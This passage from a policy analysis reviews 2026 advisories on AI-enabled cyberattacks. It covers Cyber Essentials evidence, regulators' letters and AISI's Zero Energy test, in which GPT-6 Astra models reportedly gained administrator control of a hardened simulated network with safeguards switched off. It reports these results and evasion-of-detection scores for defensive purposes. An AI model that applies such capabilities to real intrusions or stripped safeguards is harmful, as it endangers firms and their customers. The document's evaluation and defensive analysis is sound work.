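Attackers' methods also depend on which weaknesses firms leave open, since they don't need a sophisticated attack while a default password works. If most firms fixed their simple weaknesses, some criminals would give up and others would try more sophisticated attacks, which AI makes easier. Past incidents are therefore a good guide to what a firm should fix first, but they are less useful for deciding when it has done enough.

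### Does Cyber Essentials work?

The government's favourite evidence for Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, a figure it cites in its October 2025 letter. Feryal Clark, then the minister for cyber security, had already used the figure in an October 2024 speech to argue that the scheme "is working" (UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*). An earlier version of the comparison, in the NCSC's 2023 annual review, put the difference at 80%. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), that comparison was between certified organisations and uncertified ones with the same insurance policy.

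Comparing holders of the same policy rules out differences in what the insurer covers, but not differences between the firms. A business that applies for a certificate usually has somebody who cares about security, and that person probably improves it in other ways too. Some firms may also put off applying because they know their systems would fail the assessment. These firms would have had more incidents anyway, which makes the certificate look more effective than it is.

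Certified firms claim at 8% of the rate of other firms. If they would have claimed at some fraction *s* of the others' rate without the scheme, because they are more careful, then the scheme reduces their claims by 1 − 0.08/*s*. That is an 84% reduction if they would have claimed half as often anyway, and 68% if they would have claimed a quarter as often. The scheme would have no effect only if the other firms would have claimed 12.5 times as often as the certified firms without it, which is hard to believe. So the controls probably prevent a good many claims, though fewer than the 92% gap suggests.

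Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks. Small organisations that got free cover with their certificate may forget they have it, so if the data includes their policies, it would miss some losses. Espionage may go unnoticed for years and lead to no claim.

The UK government has not been careful with the number. In a press release for a 2026 campaign, it wrote that certified organisations had made 92% fewer claims "last year", "proving it works". Clark gave the same percentage in 2024, so either the result was identical or somebody reused the old figure. "Fewer claims" is also a worse description than "less likely to claim". The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, and such a small group would make fewer claims in total even if the scheme did nothing.

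The UK government published an independent evaluation of the scheme, the *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation*, on the day of Clark's speech. Much of its evidence comes from a survey. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* reports that 82% of the users surveyed were confident that the controls protect against common threats, and 80% believed that they reduce risk in their own organisation. CyberSmart adds that 80% thought certification could reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, and 69% thought it had made them more competitive.

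These answers are worth having, since a scheme that its users thought useless would be in trouble, but they measure users' confidence in the scheme. People who have paid for a certificate and filled in the questionnaire tend to think it was worthwhile, and few can know which attacks the controls stopped. Clark also said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. But these organisations are probably choosier about suppliers in other ways too, which could explain some of the difference.

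A technical test avoids the problem of comparing different kinds of firm because the tester can examine the same system with and without the controls. The 2024 evaluation cites a technical test from 2015. *UK government urges businesses to strengthen cybersecurity with Cyber Essentials certification*, an unsigned article, reports that this test found the controls could mitigate 99% of internet-borne vulnerabilities. However, mitigating a vulnerability can mean only making it less harmful, and a test of known vulnerabilities does not show what happens when an attacker adapts.

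The remaining 1% also matters more when searching takes little effort. If a network has *n* weaknesses and the controls have a 99% chance of fixing or blocking each one, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.99^*n*. For 20 weaknesses this is 18%, and for 100 it is 63%. This calculation treats weaknesses as independent, which real ones are not, and many real weaknesses are of no use to an attacker. But an AI agent can keep looking after a human attacker would tire, so it may find a usable weakness that the human would miss.

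The evidence is consistent with Kendall and Jarvis's statement that the scheme "protects against the most common attacks". It does not support the claim in the UK government's official overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, that the scheme helps to protect against "almost all cyber threats". The insurance comparison, the survey and the technical test all predate Mythos Preview, so they cannot show how well the controls work against an AI attacker.

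### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a much harder test than "The Last Ones". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review the design.

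According to Help Net Security, the network is protected by separate management of its three parts, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated defenses against malicious software. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems without human help.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
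|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short one other GPT-6 Astra run. With twelve successes in twelve attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, but even that rate would be dangerous for the network's owner. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on the first try, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even the median run cost less than the £320 that the smallest firms pay for Cyber Essentials at full price.

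Zero Energy was in several ways better protected than Cyber Essentials requires, so it is strong evidence that a certificate alone won't stop the best models once they have reached a firm's internal network. However, its machines ran updates from before September 2026, so a firm that kept to the 14-day deadline might have been better patched, depending on when the institute ran the tests. The testers also had to switch off a group of Windows security features that did not work well on simulated machines.

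A setup mistake matters more, because it gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. In effect, they started after a successful break-in, though still without a login. Much of Cyber Essentials is meant to prevent that break-in, and the test can't show whether it would have done so. The institute plans a new version with one starting position outside the network and one inside, which should help to settle this.

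The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. This makes the result harder to apply to a real company but no more reassuring, because real users fall for tricks and old equipment has weaknesses that nobody has fixed. Infosecurity Magazine reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Haigh nevertheless warned against reading too much into the results. OpenAI's models ran with their safeguards off, whereas the public versions have protections against such use. He wrote that the test does not prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also wrote that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team (the people who watch a company's network for intruders and respond to them), which Zero Energy did not have.

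Haigh's caveat about safeguards will probably hold only for a while, because he expects open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could already compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human guiding the model could produce better ones.

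The caveat about security teams has stronger support. The evaluation company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately, and the model averaged a 100% success rate in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on tasks that required it to avoid detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. This suggests that the models have become much better at breaking in than at staying hidden, which fits the NCSC's observation in November that AI-driven attacks are noisy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

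If so, the most valuable thing a firm can add to the basics is someone who can spot an intruder and act quickly. The April letter hardly covers this. None of the five Cyber Essentials controls requires a firm to watch its network, and Early Warning reports only what the NCSC's sources see. Large organisations should do better at this if they follow the ministers' advice to use the Cyber Assessment Framework, since detecting attacks is one of its four objectives. A medium-sized firm would have to work out for itself how to detect and respond to intruders.

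Haigh did not think the December results called for new kinds of protection. He acknowledged that none of his advice was new and wrote that the necessary tools and standards already exist, but argued that it had become more urgent for organisations to put them in place and check that they work. This is a better version of the claim in the April letter. The measures are the same if "hygiene" covers everything that good security teams already do, including continuous monitoring and practised recovery, but not if it means five controls and a questionnaire. Overby says that Horne himself calls Cyber Essentials a starting point rather than the end goal.

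### The industry's own letter

AI developers and security companies had already given a gloomier warning than the ministers. On 27 August, more than 100 companies published an open letter warning that attacks using AI would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. In *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*, Coker (2026) summarises their view that current security approaches are not equipped for the coming surge. OpenAI led the effort, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed. The number of signatories later passed 150, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

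The first principle in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* is that "status quo security won't be enough". The explanation is mostly about neglected basics: unpatched software, weak authentication, excessive permissions and old systems. This letter and the one from Kendall and Jarvis could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other directly, because the companies are describing what firms actually do and the ministers were describing what firms should do.

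The disagreement is about how much firms need beyond the basics. The August letter fills several of the gaps in the April one. In it, the companies ask every organisation to treat cyber defence like an incident that takes precedence over everything except critical business operations, and to upgrade or replace weak systems. Where a system can't be patched without disrupting an essential service, they ask the organisation to add other protections and check that they work. They also ask organisations to hold AI-generated code to a higher security standard, use cheaper AI models to check most of their systems, and save the most capable models for the hardest problems. The companies make requests of governments, security vendors and AI developers too. But like the ministers, they set no deadline and name no sum of money.

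Many of the signatories would profit if readers followed this advice. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models, and CrowdStrike, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. Sophos, another security vendor, said it signed because cyber defence is "a shared responsibility" (Peterson, in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*), which is true, but Sophos could also gain sales. The conflict of interest matters more for the remedy than for the warning, because the NCSC and the AI Security Institute have no products to sell and reached a similar view of the threat. A firm should want independent evidence before it buys an AI security tool with money that could have replaced its old servers.

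The letter's requests to AI developers are also its mildest. The signatories ask them to provide "responsible model access", "significant funding", training and support, and to invest in testing and in fixing the problems it finds. Only the word "responsible" might suggest that a developer should delay or withhold a model that is good at hacking. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) points out that the companies are warning about their own technology, and Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* compares this to the horror film in which the call comes from inside the house.

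### Who should bear the burden?

That joke also contains a serious objection to the April letter. Ministers asked the likely victims of attacks to spend time and money protecting themselves, but asked nothing of the companies that wrote the vulnerable software or built the models that can exploit it. A bakery created neither problem and can do little about their causes.

The objection is strongest for software makers, because they can fix a weakness once for all their customers. TechRadar reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser. An earlier Anthropic model had found 22 in a previous version. A business such as a bakery could not have found these vulnerabilities itself, and now only has to install the update. Software makers were therefore an obvious audience if ministers wanted the greatest reduction in risk per hour of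 work.

The letter's advice on suppliers does not fill the gap either. Kendall and Jarvis suggested that firms bring Cyber Essentials requirements into their supply chains, but the certificate covers a supplier's own computers and accounts, and very little about the products the supplier sells. A software company can pass and still ship insecure software. The August letter is better on this point because it asks organisations to "raise the security bar" for what they buy. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the trade body's reaction for the technology industry, says that business leaders should be concerned but suggests no changes to software makers' products.

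The most likely reason for the omission is that ministers saw this as a matter for other channels. A week after the letter, the UK government called on leading AI companies to help it build AI-powered defences for the country's most critical networks, but it did not ask them to make their models less dangerous.

Defenders of the letter can reply that firms would still be exposed if every Western AI developer behaved perfectly. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that Mythos is part of a class of capabilities that will probably spread, citing a cyber model from OpenAI and a Chinese company that reports significant progress with its own system. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were only months behind the frontier. Firms would also still need the basics if software were better, because an update protects only those who install it,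 and no software maker can stop a customer from reusing a password.

This reply shows that firms have to act, but not that nobody else should. A delay of several months before a dangerous capability becomes freely available would help a lot if software makers used the time to fix their products, and the Mozilla example suggests that they could fix a great deal. So the objection is a fair criticism of what the government asked for and whom it asked. But it changes little for a firm deciding what to do about the letter, since the firm will suffer the damage from an attack no matter who was to blame for the weakness.

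## How regulators and other governments word the same warning

Firms soon received more demanding requests than Kendall and Jarvis had made. During 2026, regulators and security agencies in Britain, the euro area, Australia, Hong Kong, New York and Singapore wrote about the same threat. They agreed on most of the remedy, which was to fix known weaknesses faster, but differed in whom they addressed, how much they asked and whether they planned to check that firms complied. The European Central Bank was the most demanding and gave banks a deadline for a written plan.

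### Ofcom's letter to operators of essential services

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, wrote six days after the ministers did. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), addressed operators of essential services, which have specific security duties under UK law because so many people depend on them.

Natalie Black, who runs Ofcom's infrastructure work, asked operators to assess the security risks from frontier models and act on what they find, put in place measures in line with the Cyber Assessment Framework, and follow the NCSC's advice, including its recent note on frontier AI. The ministers had been vague about who should use the Framework, but Black wrote that Ofcom expected operators to use it. She also called continued investment in cyber defence "critical", which is more than the ministers said about money.

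Her promise to follow up probably matters more than any of this. She wrote that Ofcom would be in touch to "take stock of progress so far". She gave no date and asked for no reply, so an operator could in principle do nothing until Ofcom made contact. But it would then have to explain itself to a regulator with powers over it, which is a better reason to act than anything in the ministers' letter. Whether the words "we expect" add to an operator's existing duties is a legal question. Either way, an operator would be wise to keep a record of what it did and when.

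Black was vague about what would satisfy Ofcom. She asked for "appropriate" action and "appropriate" measures, and did not say which parts of the Framework matter most against AI threats, so two operators could read her letter in good faith and do quite different things.

### The UK financial authorities' joint statement

On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, published a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They wrote for regulated financial firms and for financial market infrastructures, the systems that settle payments and trades. The authorities judged that firms should already be taking steps in five domains:

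- Governance and strategy: boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to set direction. Spending should reflect the threat, including the extra exposure from systems that their makers no longer support, and firms should consider whether they have the right insurance.
- Vulnerabilities: firms should be able to sort, prioritise and fix weaknesses faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where it helps, while controlling the risk that the fixes themselves cause trouble.
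- Third parties: firms should know which outside applications, code libraries and services they have built into their networks, including open-source software, and be ready to fix large numbers of weaknesses that others find.
- Protection: firms should control access, secure their networks and protect their data so that an AI model has less to attack. They should consider automated and AI-based defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks.
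- Response and recovery: firms should be able to recover quickly, and should read the examples of good practice that the regulators published in October 2025.

The authorities' statement covers faster patching, legacy systems and AI for defence, three of the main gaps in the ministers' letter. The authorities also acknowledged a difficulty with faster patching. A bank that takes down its own payment system with a rushed update harms its customers about as surely as a hacker would. But they did not say how fast firms should patch, so a firm cannot tell from the statement whether its current speed is enough.

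The authorities added in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless reads the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing rules. Both descriptions are probably right, because a rule that requires a bank to manage its vulnerabilities can stay the same while the bank has to act faster to satisfy it. A bank that complied comfortably in 2025 may therefore no longer comply.

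The authorities did not ask anyone to reply. They planned to follow up through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), where they work with the industry on keeping financial services running. CMORG had held a webinar on frontier AI the day before, and it published guidance for firms in June. This kind of follow-up spreads good practice, but a firm that wants to avoid attention can stay quiet.

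### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) published a joint call to leaders in business and government. The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six officials signed, including Richard Horne for the NCSC and, for the United States, the heads of the National Security Agency's (NSA) cyber security arm and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

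The agencies recommended five practical actions, which they described as "not new, but are now urgent":

1. Reduce the attack surface by limiting access and outside connections, and isolate systems that do not need to be exposed.
2. Patch faster, with particular attention to operational systems that go a long time between updates.
3. Deal with legacy systems, which the agencies called "strategic liabilities".
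4. Strengthen access controls, with strong authentication and regular reviews of who can reach critical systems.
5. Prepare for incidents by testing plans and training teams, on the assumption that breaches will happen.

This list is better than the ministers' for a firm that already has the basics, because each item concerns a part of the network that attackers use. The agencies also urged leaders to give their security staff authority and resources, and to use AI to find weaknesses and spot unusual behaviour. They told boards that leaders must not only have controls but also be confident that they will work in a real incident.

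A very small firm would get less out of the warning. The Australian agency's page lists small businesses among the intended readers, but a shop with three laptops needs the NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit more than "defence in depth". The agencies also demanded speed throughout, but they gave no deadlines for patching or replacing old equipment and no plan to ask anyone about progress. They only give advice, so they could hardly have enforced a deadline, but they could have suggested one, as the NCSC did in December for internet-connected systems.

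### How capable did they say the models were?

The letters also describe the threat differently. Kendall and Jarvis called Mythos Preview "substantially more capable" than the models the AI Security Institute had assessed before. Six days later, Black cited the institute's evaluation and wrote that the model was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities.

The institute's results give both words some support. On the simulated company network, Mythos Preview got only somewhat further on average than the next best model, which could be called an increment. But it was also the first model to finish, and an intruder who takes control of a whole network is much worse for its owner than one who gets stuck. The ministers' word is therefore better. Black called the result "a clear escalation" in her next sentence, so she probably chose her adverb badly and didn't mean to disagree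 with the ministers. A director briefing a board should use the institute's numbers instead of either adverb.

The UK financial authorities made a stronger claim than either. The FCA and its partners wrote that current models "are already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and do it faster, at greater scale and more cheaply. The claims about speed, scale and cost are easy to defend. The claim about skill goes further than the institute's April evaluation, which left open how the model would do against a well-defended network. The authorities may have seen evidence that was not public. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported the sentence as a view that models "may already exceed" skilled people in speed, scale and cost, so a compliance officer who reads only its summary gets a milder warning than the regulators gave.

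The Five Eyes agencies forecast that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations within months rather than years, and they avoided comparing the models with human hackers. The forecast has held up well so far, since models solved the Zero Energy network sooner than even the AI Security Institute had predicted.

### The European Central Bank sets a deadline

On 7 July 2026, Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to the chief executives of the banks that the ECB supervises directly, which are mostly the euro area's largest. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she told each bank to send its supervisors an action plan by 31 October. The plan had to contain concrete measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timetable.

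In the short term, Buch wanted banks to patch faster, improve their monitoring and AI-based defences, and check that they were managing their suppliers' risks properly. She wanted them to start with whatever is exposed to the internet. For the longer term, she asked them to replace or update legacy technology and get better at recovering from attacks. A much more detailed annex recommends, for instance, that banks write rapid patching into their contracts with IT providers and rehearse for attacks that are unusually fast or that spread through a zero-day.

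As follow-up, each bank's supervisory team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors its progress. The ECB then compares all the plans and tells the banks what it has learned. Supervisors can later hold each bank to the plan it wrote, whereas no British minister had such a document from every recipient after April.

But the October deadline applied only to the plan. Banks proposed their own timetables for the repairs, so a bank could have met the deadline with a plan to replace its oldest systems in 2029, unless its supervisors objected. Banks also had almost four months to write the plan. In that time, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would have grown by about three quarters, based on the AI Security Institute's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months. Buch seems to have seen the problem, since she also told banks to act "without delay" in assessing the threat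 and fixing the faults that earlier inspections had found. That may be the most useful request in the letter, because supervisors already have a list of those faults for each bank, and banks can start fixing them without a new plan.

She also lightened the banks' workload, which is rare in letters of this kind. The ECB postponed its yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on the AI threat, and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. The same few people in a bank often patch the systems, write the plans and answer the supervisors, so an extra request without such a concession can delay the repairs it is meant to encourage.

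Buch wrote in the annex that banks could consider whether their decisions about accepting risk, including their policies on new loans, still fit the threat. If banks take up this suggestion, it could affect companies well outside banking. For example, a manufacturer that never received a letter may hear about frontier AI when it applies for credit.

### Australia: the firm's own AI, and evidence for the board

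The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, wrote to the whole industry on 30 April, mainly about firms' own use of AI. APRA (2026) shared what it had learned from studying a group of large firms in late 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic could have been worried about Mythos.

Boards relied too much on vendors' presentations. Access controls had not yet adjusted to AI agents, which need accounts and permissions just as employees do. Staff used AI tools outside the approved controls, and firms mostly relied on written policies or on catching misuse afterwards rather than blocking it technically. Few firms had tested how they would replace an important AI supplier. APRA therefore expected firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools, control what agents can do, keep humans involved in high-risk decisions and have a fallback wherever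 AI supports a critical operation. It said less about attacks by frontier models, for which it mainly asked firms to patch software quickly and pay attention to cyber hygiene.

APRA was unusually open about the consequences. It wrote that if firms fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity, it will take stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, "pursue enforcement".

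The country's financial markets regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), followed on 8 May. ASIC's *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026) lists twelve steps for holders of Australian financial services licences and firms that trade on the markets. Most are familiar, but ASIC asked firms to think about the difficulties that daily patching would bring, a much faster pace than the 14 days in Cyber Essentials. It also asked them to put the letter itself before their board and risk committees. This is easy to do, and the minutes will show whether directors discussed it.

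ASIC then told directors not to rely on assurances alone, but to see test results, audit findings, lessons from incidents and independent checks. This usefully corrects a habit that a code built around "gaining assurance" can encourage, where a manager reports that everything is fine and the board records that it has been assured. ASIC could also point to a recent case against a similar company for the same omission, which is harder for a director to ignore than general advice. It had sued FIIG Securities over failures in cyber security, and the court ordered the firm to pay A$2.5 million.

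Neither Australian regulator set a deadline or asked for a reply. They followed up in person with nine roundtables in June and July, attended by more than 600 people. On 27 August, APRA (2026) urged the industry to move from awareness to "decisive action", and ASIC (2026) released a checklist for boards and executives. ASIC and APRA's *Resilience at frontier AI speed* reports that roundtable participants also spoke of the need to match awareness with evidence that firms had carried out and tested their measures. APRA's wording suggests that, almost four months after the letters, the two regulators were surer that firms had understood the warning than that they had acted on it, but this is weak evidence because regulators nearly always want more action.

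### Hong Kong, New York and Singapore

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) gave recovery more attention in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), a circular it sent to the chief executives of its banks on 2 June. The HKMA reasoned that faster and more intense attacks make breaches more likely, so banks should review how they would respond as well as how they keep attackers out. It asked banks with a "secure tertiary data backup", a third and specially protected copy of their data, to look for improvements, and asked those that had decided against one to reconsider.

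This is much more specific than anything the UK ministers wrote about recovery. The HKMA set no date and asked for no reply, but it announced a task force to share intelligence about AI-driven attacks. It also announced a new framework for testing whether banks can recover from a breach, with a first trial at selected banks in late 2026. A test can reveal problems that don't show up in a written plan, such as a backup that can't be restored.

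New York's Department of Financial Services published two letters on 21 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) says the one on frontier AI was for chief information security officers, whereas Kendall and Jarvis wrote to business leaders. Security officers will understand the advice better, but they can't approve their own budgets, so the two approaches work best together. The department's other letter offers measures to consider whenever the threat is unusually high. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* notes that neither letter creates new legal requirements, but both preview what examiners will expect.

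Singapore combined a letter with binding rules. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) told parliament that the Cyber Security Agency would write to the boards and senior leaders of all owners of critical information infrastructure, asking them, among other things, to review their cyber risks in light of AI. In July the government tightened the compulsory code for the same owners. Lee (2026), in *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyberthreats*, reports that whole boards must now account for cyber security, where previously one knowledgeable director was enough. Owners also have until the end of 2027 to get the highest level of a national cyber security certificate for the systems that support their business.

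Not all of this was a response to the AI threat. The government had announced the certificate in March, before Anthropic unveiled Mythos, and the code also requires a detection tool introduced after a state-sponsored espionage campaign against Singapore's telecoms companies in 2025. As with the stricter marking of Cyber Essentials in Britain, officials were already raising the standard for other reasons when the AI warning arrived.

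### Which gaps they filled

The next table takes the main things that Kendall and Jarvis left out and shows who asked for them.

| Sender | Faster patching | Legacy systems | Money | AI for defence | The firm's own AI | Software makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| APRA | Yes | No | No | As an option | Yes, at length | No |
| ASIC | Yes | No | Yes | Where appropriate | No | No |
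| UK financial authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consider it | No | No |
| HKMA | Only as part of a review | No | No | No | No | No |
| Five Eyes agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ECB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Only through banks' contracts |

Regulators asked for faster patching and proper funding fairly often, which suggests that Kendall and Jarvis could have done so without alarming anyone. The most neglected subject was the products that firms buy, followed by the firm's own AI. Only the Five Eyes cyber security agencies addressed software makers directly. They wrote two sentences, without detail, saying that products must be secure by design and by default and including vendors in their call to act. Financial regulators have a decent excuse, since they supervise the banks, not the companies that write the banks' software.

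### The American advice on encryption

On 2 December 2026 the US government published two texts of a different kind, about one specific technical change, the move to post-quantum cryptography. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful amount of time. A large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, could solve some of them, though nobody is known to have built one large enough. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these problems with others that experts believe are too hard for either kind of machine.

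The link to AI is a theoretical quantum attack that Anthropic disclosed on 30 November against the mathematics behind two American post-quantum standards, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Experts said the attack falls far short of breaking either standard as people use it today.

Two days later the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle things like intelligence and weapons, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It asked them to list where they depend on vulnerable encryption, adopt the algorithms on its approved list, require those algorithms when they buy equipment, and make sure they can switch again later. It told them to prioritize the parts of a device that check whether its built-in software is genuine. The NSA's reason, quoted in The Block's *NSA urges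 faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), is that these parts may be hard to update during the device's lifetime. Buying a device without the approved algorithms now could mean replacing the hardware later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that owners should isolate and monitor any system they can't fix at once.

These instructions are far easier to check than "patch faster" because a system either supports the listed algorithms or doesn't. They also have deadlines, which come from existing policy rather than the advisory. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, new commercial products for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and by 2030 owners must phase out equipment that can't run them.

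Moving quickly to post-quantum standards still makes sense, even though someone has just found a possible weakness in the mathematics behind two of them. A large quantum computer could break the older encryption with methods known since the 1990s, so a new standard with a theoretical weakness is still a clear improvement. Being able to switch algorithms would help if the weakness proves more serious. Nic Carter, a venture capitalist quoted by The Block, drew a similar conclusion from the NSA's continued recommendation of the type of cryptography that Anthropic studied. He also speculated, without offering evidence, that a laboratory might have secretly found a faster way to break today's encryption with ordinary computers.

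The NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They did not name the affected cryptography, which left room for guesses. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* adds that they gave no timelines or technical requirements either. The agencies called on government and industry to upgrade faster, and promised to work more closely with companies in finance, energy, healthcare and other critical sectors.

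The NSA also described the threat differently in two texts published on the same day. In its own release, it called the AI discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In the joint statement, it agreed that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Both can be true if the danger is serious but still some years away. A reader who saw only one of the texts would misjudge how urgent the threat is.

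Starting early matters because spies can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a capable quantum computer. If information must stay secret for *x* years and moving to new encryption takes *y* years, the owner is too late when *x* + *y* is greater than the number of years until such a computer exists. A hospital whose records must stay private for 20 years may already be too late, while a shop whose card data will be useless to thieves within a few years has more time.

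None of this obliges an ordinary company to do anything. Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June, sets a policy of moving federal systems to the new standards and helping critical infrastructure owners move theirs, according to the text in Embedded Computing Design's *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412* (2026). In Britain, the NCSC published a voluntary timetable in March 2025. It advises organisations to find their vulnerable encryption and plan the move by 2028, make the highest-priority changes by 2031, and finish by 2035. The US War Department also has a 2031 target, but it is for the department's own forces.

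The burden falls in a more sensible place here than it did in the ministers' letter. The White House is bringing together AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers, and Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others say they are working to make the change across the internet. Most small firms will get much of the new encryption through ordinary updates to their browsers, phones and cloud services. Larger firms have to find the old encryption in their own software and long-lived equipment. Buch told banks to start on post-quantum cryptography but promised a separate letter about it. This was a good way to handle the two subjects, because a project that takes years shouldn't compete for attention with a patch due this week.

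### The communications compared

| Sender and date (2026) | Addressees | Main actions | Deadline | Follow-up | Legal hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK ministers, 15 April | All businesses | Board discussion, Cyber Essentials, NCSC advice | Next board meeting, for the discussion only | None | None |
| Ofcom, 21 April | Operators of essential services | Assess AI risks, apply the Cyber Assessment Framework, follow NCSC advice | None | Ofcom will "take stock", no date | Existing security duties |
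| APRA, 30 April | Australian banks, insurers and pension funds | Control the firm's own AI, patch promptly | None | Supervision, roundtables, possible enforcement | Prudential standards |
| ASIC, 8 May | Australian financial licensees and market participants | Twelve steps, and discuss the letter at the board | None | Roundtables and a checklist | Licence obligations and the FIIG judgment |
| UK financial authorities, 15 May | Regulated financial firms and market infrastructures | Steps in five domains | None | Through CMORG | Operational resilience rules |
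| HKMA, 2 June | Hong Kong banks | Review defences, recovery and backups | None | Task force, and a trial of recovery tests in late 2026 | Existing supervisory requirements |
| Five Eyes agencies, 22 June | Leaders of all organisations | Five practical actions, AI for defence | None | None | None |
| ECB, 7 July | Banks under direct ECB supervision | Written action plan | 31 October 2026 | Supervisors discuss and monitor each plan | The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act |
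| NSA, 2 December | Owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems | Move to post-quantum cryptography | "Immediately", with 2027 and 2030 in existing policy | Owners report vulnerable systems | Policy on national security systems |
| White House office, NSA and CISA, 2 December | US government and industry | Upgrade infrastructure faster | None | Closer work with companies | None for private firms |

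## Where advice ends and legal duty begins

A request in an advisory letter can already be a legal duty. When Ofcom told operators of essential services to act on the AI threat, it was referring to a duty that dates from 2018. Kendall and Jarvis told every business to get a Cyber Essentials certificate, which most of their readers had no duty to hold, although nearly all of them had a duty to protect personal data.

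To tell which requests are legal duties, a firm needs to know which laws apply to it, what those laws protect, and what it has promised in its contracts. Searching statutes for the letter's wording isn't enough, because UK law mostly requires "appropriate" or "reasonable" security and leaves firms to work out what that means. For example, none of the four laws below contains a 14-day patching deadline.

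### The four main UK laws

| Law | Who it covers | Duty | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services, and larger online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers | Appropriate and proportionate security for the systems behind the service | 72 hours | £17 million |
| UK GDPR | Almost every organisation that handles personal data | Security appropriate to the risk | 72 hours, unless harm to people is unlikely | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
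| Financial regulators' rules | Banks, insurers and other regulated firms | Control IT risks, and for larger firms keep important services running through severe disruption | Immediately, for serious matters | No fixed limit |
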